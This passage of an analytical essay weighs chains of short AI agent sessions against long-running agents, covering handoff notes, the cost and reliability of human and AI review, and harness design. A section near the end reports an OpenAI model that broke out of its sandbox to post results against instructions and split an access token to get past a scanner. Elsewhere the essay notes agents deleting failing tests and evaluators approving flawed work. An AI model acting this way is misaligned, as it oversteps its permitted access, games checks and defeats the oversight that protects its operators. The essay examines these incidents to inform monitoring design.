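A new session can check the state of the project before reading the note. It can run the tests, count the converted tables and compare last month's invoices from the old and new systems. These findings come from the work itself, so an overconfident sentence in the note can't distort them. A program can run many of these checks before the session starts and put the results in the prompt.

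This takes time and recovers only what the files and tests show. It would also reproduce session 5's mistake if session 5 had written code that closes those accounts and a test that confirms it. Only something outside the chain's output, such as the old system's invoices, would reveal the error.

Comparing the two accounts seems better than relying on either. If the note lists 41 converted tables and a count finds 40, either the session made a mistake or its notes are unreliable, and both are worth knowing. Separate reviewing sessions, like Cognition's, could do the same for decisions if they formed their own view of the code before reading the reasons for it.

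### Someone reading the notes

People can read the handoffs of a short chain. Reading the billing project's 59 notes at five minutes each would take about five hours. At a minute each, the 70,000 messages and files on the Hugging Face board would take one person about 29 working weeks, and METR's investigators had to use AI agents to get through them.

People reading the notes are good at catching an openly stated plan, such as a suggestion to group changes so that the finance manager sees fewer requests, but much worse at catching a claim whose source is no longer recorded. In the decluttering task, the user profile accurately recorded the user's preferences, so a reader would have seen the problem only by asking what a later session might do with it.

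## How much human review the handoffs can get

Many advocates of chains count on a person to judge each session's work before the next one starts. In Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, the planner's safety depends on that judgement. But the reviewer has to fit the reviews into a working day and still look closely enough to notice when something is wrong.

Suppose someone spends ten minutes on each billing session, reading the handoff note, looking at the changes and deciding whether to go on. Reviewing the 59 handoffs and the finished system then takes ten hours, for work that would take a skilled person 120. If the company cut its sessions to half an hour to make each one easier to judge, 240 reviews of ten minutes would take 40 hours. The true figure would probably be lower, because a half-hour piece is quicker to review. If five of the ten minutes go on recalling where the project stands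 and five on the work itself, each half-hour piece takes a little over six minutes and all 240 take 25 hours, which is still two and a half times as long as reviewing the original sessions.

Ten minutes is also a short time to review a code change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, and the median one touched 189 lines. A reviewer with ten minutes for that change would have about three seconds a line.

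### Work waiting for a reviewer

A reviewer who needs ten minutes per result can handle six an hour. If results arrive at random and review times also vary at random, the average time from a result's arrival to a decision is 1/(6 − a) hours, where a is the number arriving per hour. The table's last column shows the same calculation for a reviewer who takes eight minutes.

| Results arriving per hour | Share of time a ten-minute reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision, ten-minute reviews | Average time to a decision, eight-minute reviews |
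|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 24 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

When results arrive at six an hour, the backlog grows without limit, even though the reviewer in theory has just enough time to check them all. A company that wants quick decisions therefore has to pay for reviewers who are free for much of the day. It also has a strong reason to hurry them, because at 5.5 results an hour, spending two minutes less on each cuts the average wait from two hours to half an hour.

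A single chain can't create such a backlog, because its next session doesn't start until the reviewer has accepted the last one. If an agent finishes a session in 15 minutes, one chain occupies the reviewer for ten minutes in every 25, and the billing project takes 25 hours. But ten chains sharing that reviewer would complete only six sessions an hour in total, so each project would take about 100 hours, and faster agents would hardly shorten that.

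The company could let the next session start while the last one waits for review. But with a two-hour wait and 15-minute sessions, a rejected result would already have about eight sessions built on it. Agents also work at night, so three results an hour add up to 504 a week, while a reviewer working 40 hours can handle 240.

### What happened when coding sped up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

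By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
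| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

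The queue behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. Among changes that got a human review with comments, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more changes skipped careful review.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This may be because the comments reviewers no longer had time to write hadn't been preventing many faults. But the study had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code is to maintain, so it could have missed slower damage. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and the researchers regard its productivity gains as closer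 to an upper bound than to a typical result.

Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and having a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and software releases by 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure excludes agents that work alone because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

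Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, a low value, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the simplest version of such a model, with both inputs weighted equally, doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises final output by 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

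They infer the human bottleneck from this pattern, without observing people at work. Some of the extra code may have been worth less, and total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the four app stores they checked. The study still suggests that a company could run twice as many chains and finish only slightly more projects.

### How closely people look

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct.

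Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on code they cared about, which may explain much of the low overall rate. It doesn't explain the decline, since the stakes were the same throughout. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could account for some of the decline.

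People seem to take a review at a handoff more seriously than a request to run one command. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject a sound plan because they want something else, but they have at least read it. This suggests that the person reviewing the billing project should concentrate on what the next session will do and leave single commands to permissions and programs.

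An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. People can interrupt only while they are watching, so they can't supervise this way when a chain runs overnight and shows them each finished result.

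AI-written changes to open-source projects can get little review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub. No human or AI reviewed 61% of them, and only 16% had a human reviewer. Many of the pull requests may have been changes that nobody wanted.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans helped review the two at nearly the same rate, about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the share of careful reviews is unknown.

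Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written code less at first than code from a person, but the checks they described and their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for both. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that most respondents had more pull requests to review and saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem. Both surveys rely on what people say they do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved more and more changes without commenting.

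### Making ten hours go further

If the company has limited hours for human review, it can review a random sample of the work, review only risky work, have people write tests instead of reading results, or use AI reviewers.

**A random sample.** The reviewer could pick 12 of the sixty sessions at random and spend 50 minutes on each, instead of ten minutes on every session. If exactly one session contains a serious fault, the sample will miss it four times out of five. If three sessions do, the sample will include at least one of them about half the time, and the reviewer may still overlook the fault. Sampling is therefore a weak way to protect a single project. It is better for measuring how many faults the company's other checks let through, because the reviewer has time to examine each session properly and the company can pool samples from many projects. If the company chooses the sample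 only after the work is done, an agent also can't confine its bad work to sessions nobody will review.

People can review only the risky steps. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves some of Meta's code changes without human review. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. RADAR first excludes sensitive code and changes from untested sources. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each change is to cause a failure in a live system. Next, a language model reads the change and accepts it only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and everything in the change belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code. RADAR runs automatic tests last.

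RADAR has put more than 331,000 changes into Meta's code. They were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place, so these figures don't show that automatic review matches human review.

The scoring also misses faults. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A score that good would send six of the 60 billing sessions to the reviewer, who could spend 100 minutes on each, but two in five of the worst faults would be in the other 54. The billing company would also have no record of past incidents to train such a model on.

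The billing company could copy a simpler part of Meta's system, which lets a recurring type of AI job skip human review only after 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections. The company could review the first ten table conversions closely and, if those matched the old system's invoices, review later ones lightly. It should always review the final step on live customer records. Anthropic advises most users to rely on its classifier, but recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Light review could still miss a conversion that mishandles blank end dates, because it would look as routine as the rest.

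**Tests in place of reading.** A person can write down the right results once, and a program can then compare every session's work with them. This takes the same amount of human time for sixty sessions as for 240. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows why the right results need to be written down, in experiments with five short functions that each contained a planted bug. One function estimated a rate between two known rates and used the wrong method for its field. Five AI reviews in a row called it correct, because the code was sound in itself and nothing in it stated the convention. The experiments are tiny, but the blank end date is the same kind of fault, and a human reviewer who didn't know that blank means "still active" would miss it too. An hour with the finance manager, listing what each odd value in the old data means, may prevent more errors than an hour of reading code.

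**AI reviewers.** Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark from code changes that had introduced bugs people later confirmed. They gave an AI reviewer each change without mentioning the bug, and counted a success if one of its first five comments identified it. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found about 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and 64% of those found only after the change was merged. Human reviewers had presumably missed many of the bugs in the second group, so AI and human reviewers can each catch some bugs the other misses.

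If the billing project's only check caught 72% of bad sessions, the project's chance of success would be about 42%, compared with 73% in the earlier calculation, where the check caught 90%. AI reviewers may do worse on the company's own code. On private code from one large company, their scores fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs depended on knowledge from outside the change. They were also weaker on large changes, and some trusted misleading descriptions or comments. A handoff note could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

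The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which take up a person's time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but didn't find more major ones or save any time. AI reviewers can also be too lenient with the work they grade, which the next section covers.

The reviewer doesn't have to be a better model than the one that did the work. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that when models were asked for a security review of 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws, they recognised the flaws in 70 (79%). A separate reviewing session can therefore catch many mistakes because its task is to look for them. In this test every piece was faulty and the request named the type of fault, so 79% is probably higher than the company could expect at an ordinary handoff.

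### What a review of one session misses

Even a careful reviewer who reads only one session's work can miss code that duplicates something elsewhere in the project. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests contained nearly twice as much redundant code as people's, because the agents wrote new code where they could have reused old code. Yet reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to the agents' pull requests than to people's. Duplicate code works and passes its tests, so a reviewer who sees only the new copy has no reason to object. In the billing project, sessions 12, 20 and 31 might each write their own function for reading dates. Each would pass review, and a later fix to one would leave the other two wrong.

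The same applies to decisions. A reviewer can accept session 12's rule for blank end dates, then three days later accept a conflicting rule from session 31, because each is reasonable by itself. Gradual changes are even harder to see. The finance manager could slowly lose control over approvals without anything alarming appearing in any single review.

The company could spend part of its ten hours reviewing the project as a whole. After every tenth session, someone could take an hour to compare the system with the original request, check the list of rules that sessions have chosen, and confirm who has approved what. Six such reviews would take six hours. The remaining four hours would cover 24 individual sessions, chosen for risk, at ten minutes each. The drawback is that a fault in session 1 might not be found until the review after session 10, and nine other sessions could have built on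 it by then.

The same person should do all six reviews if possible. Someone who looked at the approvals ten sessions ago can notice that the finance manager now sees half as many requests. A new reviewer would see only the current arrangement and might assume the company chose it.

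## Whether cost and competition favour one long-running agent

Ten hours of review would make the billing project slower and more expensive, and a rival supplier could offer to leave out the review. Gwern expects competition to push people out of the loop, and Cognition's early advice favoured one continuous agent. But the claim that competition will end handoffs combines three predictions: that harnesses will stop clearing the context, that companies will stop checking unfinished work, and that agents will get open-ended aims instead of bounded tasks. A supplier could do any of these without the others. Anthropic's engineers have described which parts of their harness they removed as their models improved, and which they kept.

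### How Anthropic's harness lost its parts

Anthropic's first harness for long projects, from November 2025, ran a chain of short sessions. An initializer agent turned the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing, and wrote a progress file and a start-up script. Each session read the progress file, checked that the application still worked and picked one failing feature. It built the feature, tested it in a browser, saved the code and updated the list. The next session started with a fresh context. According to *Long-running Agents*, the prompt called removing or editing tests unacceptable, because agents often delete failing tests to make the test suite pass.

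Clearing the context made up for a weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, a habit the engineers called context anxiety. Compaction didn't fix this well enough. Resets did, but they used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated. When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, place the change one model later, at Opus 4.6. Either way, resets were needed for only a release or two.

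Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, then built a harness with three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator built the product in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tried to use the running application. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The evaluator then scored the result on several criteria, and the sprint failed if any score fell below its threshold. The planner avoided technical detail because a wrong detail would have spread into everything built on it. The initializer in the first harness had sometimes caused this problem when its list of hundreds of features committed later sessions to mistaken design decisions.

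Rajasekaran had a single Opus 4.5 agent and the full harness each build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's tool looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints, and its game worked, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. Prabaker and Wilson put the harness run at about six hours and $200. It cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, so the single agent must have cost less than $10.

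Handoffs between sessions don't explain that price, because this harness had already dropped resets and ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The money paid for planning, testing, and building a much larger product. The comparison also doesn't show what a single agent would have produced with $200 and instructions to keep going.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. He first cut it back radically but couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered, so he removed one part at a time instead. Opus 4.6 came out in the meantime, and he dropped the sprints because the new model could organise the work itself. He then asked for a browser-based music studio. The job took about four hours and cost $124, and the builder worked coherently for over two of those hours without sprints.

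| | First harness, Sonnet 4.5 | Three agents, Opus 4.5 | Three agents, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reset after each feature | Continuous, with compaction | Continuous, with compaction |
| Stages of work | One feature per session | Sprints | None fixed in advance |
| Plan | A detailed list of features | A broad specification by the planner | A broad specification by the planner |
| Check | The coding agent tests its own work | A separate evaluator after every sprint | A separate evaluator after the build |

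The planner stayed because without it the builder started work immediately and made a product with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but now ran only after the build was finished. In the music studio, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After a round of repairs, it found that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. Rajasekaran considered the evaluator unnecessary overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably by itself.

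This evidence comes from a few runs by one company using its own models, and the person who built the harness was the main judge of the results. Anthropic can also change the model to suit the harness. Wilson describes a cycle in which engineers find a weakness, add a workaround to the harness, train the next model to do better and then remove the workaround. The billing company can't train its supplier's model, so it would have to test whether resets are still useful with the model it buys.

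### Why the evaluator stayed

Agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see it is mediocre. Anthropic found this worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good, but it also happened on tasks with checkable results. Using a second agent as the judge didn't solve the problem by itself, because that agent is also a language model and tends to grade language models' output generously. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for places where he disagreed with the evaluator, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable to him, though it still missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

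He found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker's explanation is that a person can see what is wrong with a painting without being able to paint a better one. That doesn't explain why the generator judges its own work so badly, and its context may be part of the reason. Prabaker and Wilson report that the team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full record but preferred a structured handoff, because reading the generator's reasoning can give the evaluator the same mistaken confidence. Cognition's reviewing agent also did best without the coding agent's history. The evaluator apparently needed a fresh context even though the generator no longer did.

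A separate critic also makes it easier to abandon a bad direction. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished but ordinary website for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth it scrapped the design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through.

But the builder ends up aiming for whatever the evaluator rewards. When the grading criteria included the phrase "museum quality", designs converged on a similar look. Claude can't hear, so the music studio's evaluator could operate the controls but not judge the tunes, which the engineers thought poor. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* notes that people still have to calibrate the evaluator and confirm the quality of the results.

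### What long runs and many runs cost

Tests on later models suggest that several agents working at once can beat one agent, but they use more tokens to do it. In June 2026 Anthropic compared single agents with teams, using Claude Mythos 5. On BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, a team of ten agents scored 4.2 percentage points higher than one agent and finished 2.7 times as fast. Each team member could use a million tokens and the single agent could use ten million, so the total token limit was the same. The team took slightly longer on the typical easier question, because coordination used up the time saved. The speeds are calculated from token counts and the time tools took, not measured directly.

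The same tests give some support to agents that keep their context. In one design, the orchestrator started a fresh subagent for each piece of work. In two others, the agents stayed alive throughout and could message one another. At every level of accuracy, at least one of these two designs was faster and used fewer tokens than the first. Anthropic thinks the fresh subagents probably used tokens re-establishing context. But the first design also differed in that its orchestrator had no search tools and had to wait for the slowest subagent, so the effect of starting fresh is hard to isolate.

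A chain also did well on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs. In July 2026, Anthropic ran it as five sessions in a row, each of which inherited the code and began with a fresh context of up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Mythos 5 went from 84% to 93%.

Those nine points are close to the 7.9 that five Mythos 5 agents working together gained over a single agent on the same benchmark in June. Each of the five also had a limit of a million tokens. Sixty sessions in sequence and sixty in parallel might then produce similar work for a similar price, with the parallel agents finishing sooner. The June team reached a 60% pass rate 3.2 times as fast as the single agent. Neither test included a single agent that kept going through compaction until it had used five million tokens, so the gains may come from the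 extra tokens and not from how the agents were arranged. Lyu and colleagues made that kind of comparison on three programs. Fresh sessions made faster early progress than an agent that resumed its own conversation.

Published prices for long runs are scarce. In Composio's *Claude Opus 5 vs Fable 5*, a software vendor's single test, one Claude Fable 5 agent built a city-building game in two hours and 24 minutes for $73.18. The products in the table are all different, so only the last column is worth comparing.

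| Run | Time | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, three agents, Opus 4.5 | about 6 hours | about $200 | $33 |
| Music studio, three agents, Opus 4.6 | about 4 hours | $124 | $31 |
| City builder, one agent, Fable 5 | 2 hours 24 minutes | $73 | $30 |

At $30 an hour, sixty 15-minute billing sessions would cost about $450. If each session after the first spent two minutes reading the handoff note and the files, the 59 handoffs would account for about $60 of that. Ten hours of a reviewer's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $1,000. A company would therefore save much more by cutting human review than by giving up fresh contexts.

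An automated evaluator is cheaper than a person if it only doubles the running time, which would add $450. If planning and evaluation multiplied the bill by 20, as they did for the game maker, the total would be $9,000, compared with $12,000 for 120 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. The company would then have good reason to ask whether every session needs an evaluator.

High prices for the best models also give companies a reason to divide the work. Willison cites billing data from 70,000 companies, in which Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 and the older Opus 4.8 for 28%. Before Fable, he writes, it felt silly to put much effort into a harness, because the next model would cost the same or less and cover up most of the problems. If the next model costs a lot more, the effort is worthwhile again. One arrangement Wilson suggests is to have the expensive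 model plan the project and a cheaper one carry out the pieces. The cheaper model then needs a written brief for each piece, so the project needs handoffs again.

### Crashes, audits and liability

Companies also need long projects to survive a crash, and they need to be able to investigate what happened. Both needs mostly call for good records rather than short sessions. Anthropic first ran its hosted agents with the model's harness, working files and history all in one container. If the container failed, the history was lost. Engineers couldn't easily investigate faults because the container often also held customers' data.

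Anthropic then moved the history into a separate log that the system only adds to. If the harness crashes, a new copy fetches the log and carries on from the last event. The log also keeps everything that compaction removes from the context, so the agent can reread the events just before a particular action. A billing agent could run this way for three weeks and recover from a dozen harness crashes without ever needing a handoff note. Anthropic calls the log a "session", which is confusing because one log can cover many context windows.

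The same redesign put passwords and access tokens out of the agent's reach. The model's code had been running alongside them, so a malicious instruction in something the agent read could have made it look them up. Anthropic points out that limiting what each token allows would assume the model can't do much with a limited token, and it expects models to keep getting cleverer. Instead, a separate program now holds the tokens and makes the calls to outside services. In the billing project, such a program could update live customer records without the final session seeing the password, but it wouldn't stop that session from requesting the wrong update.

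Waiting for a person's approval doesn't require a handoff either. *Long-running Agents* describes systems in which an agent stops with its working memory and pending action intact, uses no computing power while the person spends hours deciding, and resumes in under a second.

Liability is probably a stronger reason to keep human review than to keep short sessions. If the new billing system overcharges thousands of customers, a full log will show which agent wrote the faulty rule and when, but the company will also want to show that someone qualified approved the rule. Approval of one converted table is easier to defend than approval of three weeks' work, although many approvals at the company He and colleagues studied came without a comment. The log also takes time to read, and *Long-running Agents* lists auditing a day's unattended work as an unsolved problem.

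### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

Safety incidents can also slow the move to longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI paused access after staff saw behaviour during limited internal use that their tests had missed.

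In one case, the model was working on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was meant to cut it off from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

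In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program ran. It wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge the purpose of a whole series of actions, because each action can look acceptable alone.

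The cases count partly against the long-running agent, because persistence made this model more dangerous than its predecessors. But a two-hour session limit wouldn't have prevented the GitHub submission, which took only an hour. A half-hour limit might have, unless the handoff note recorded where the first session had been probing. Chains also have a version of the scanner's problem, because a monitor that starts afresh with each session may not detect anything wrong if one session writes half a token to a file and the next writes the other half.

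OpenAI kept the long runs and added safeguards. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been worse at this on long runs. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the agent had done, and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has looked. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, including a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill, which timed out before it ran.

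OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It gave no rates for the replays, and no outsider had checked them. Still, the company had a good reason to shorten its agents' runs and chose to watch them more closely instead.

### What competition is likely to remove

Scheduled resets look likely to become rarer, at least for the agent that does the building. Anthropic dropped them, and long-lived agents used fewer tokens than fresh ones on BrowseComp. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the two models with the largest context windows scored much the same however early they compacted. Customers hardly need to know whether an agent resets, because they buy hours of unattended work. Anthropic advertised runs of over 30 hours by Sonnet 4.5, which had context anxiety.

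I don't expect resets to disappear, though. Prabaker still sees a place for them, and neither he nor Wilson would endorse a fixed point at which a context becomes too full. Wilson would decide by testing each use. The five ProgramBench sessions kept finding things to improve, and the largest published projects, such as Carlini's compiler, are still split into many sessions. Fresh contexts also seem to be gaining a second use, checking other agents' work.

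Each simplification of the harness so far has kept automated checks, though they now come later. A single check at the end works when the builder can repair what the evaluator finds, as it did with the music studio. It works less well when a mistake spreads. The billing company, for example, might find in week three that 40 tables follow the wrong date rule. As models improve, an evaluator becomes unnecessary for work they already do reliably, but people also give better models harder work. Rajasekaran expects the useful parts of a harness to move in this way rather than disappear.

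Human checks are under more pressure because they are the largest cost in the billing calculation and delay all the other work. A sprint review by a person is easy to add to Anthropic's harness, but Prabaker prefers to turn each recurring human correction into a permanent instruction so that nobody has to repeat it. Even so, demand for people's judgement may grow. In a customer story that Anthropic published, the Japanese company Rakuten closes issues about ten times as fast with agents but keeps taking on more tasks, so its progress depends increasingly on people checking the results. Anthropic was selling the agents, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that limit.

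Tasks are getting bigger, but most published long runs still have an end. The builder of the music studio worked without sprints, but it had a specification, which the harness repeatedly gives to both the builder and the evaluator. A company that orders a migration doesn't need an agent that sets itself new goals once the old database is switched off.

Demand for open-ended aims comes instead from ongoing jobs, which have no final step. *Long-running Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending business for a month, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with suppliers. Its first attempt went badly and a second went much better. Watching a live system for faults is another ongoing job, and Anthropic reports that Cognition's Devin already does it without anyone asking. Each time Devin finds a fault, the session need only last as long as the repair. If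 the billing company keeps its agent after the migration and has it work on reducing unpaid invoices, every session may take ten minutes, but the aim they share will have no end date.
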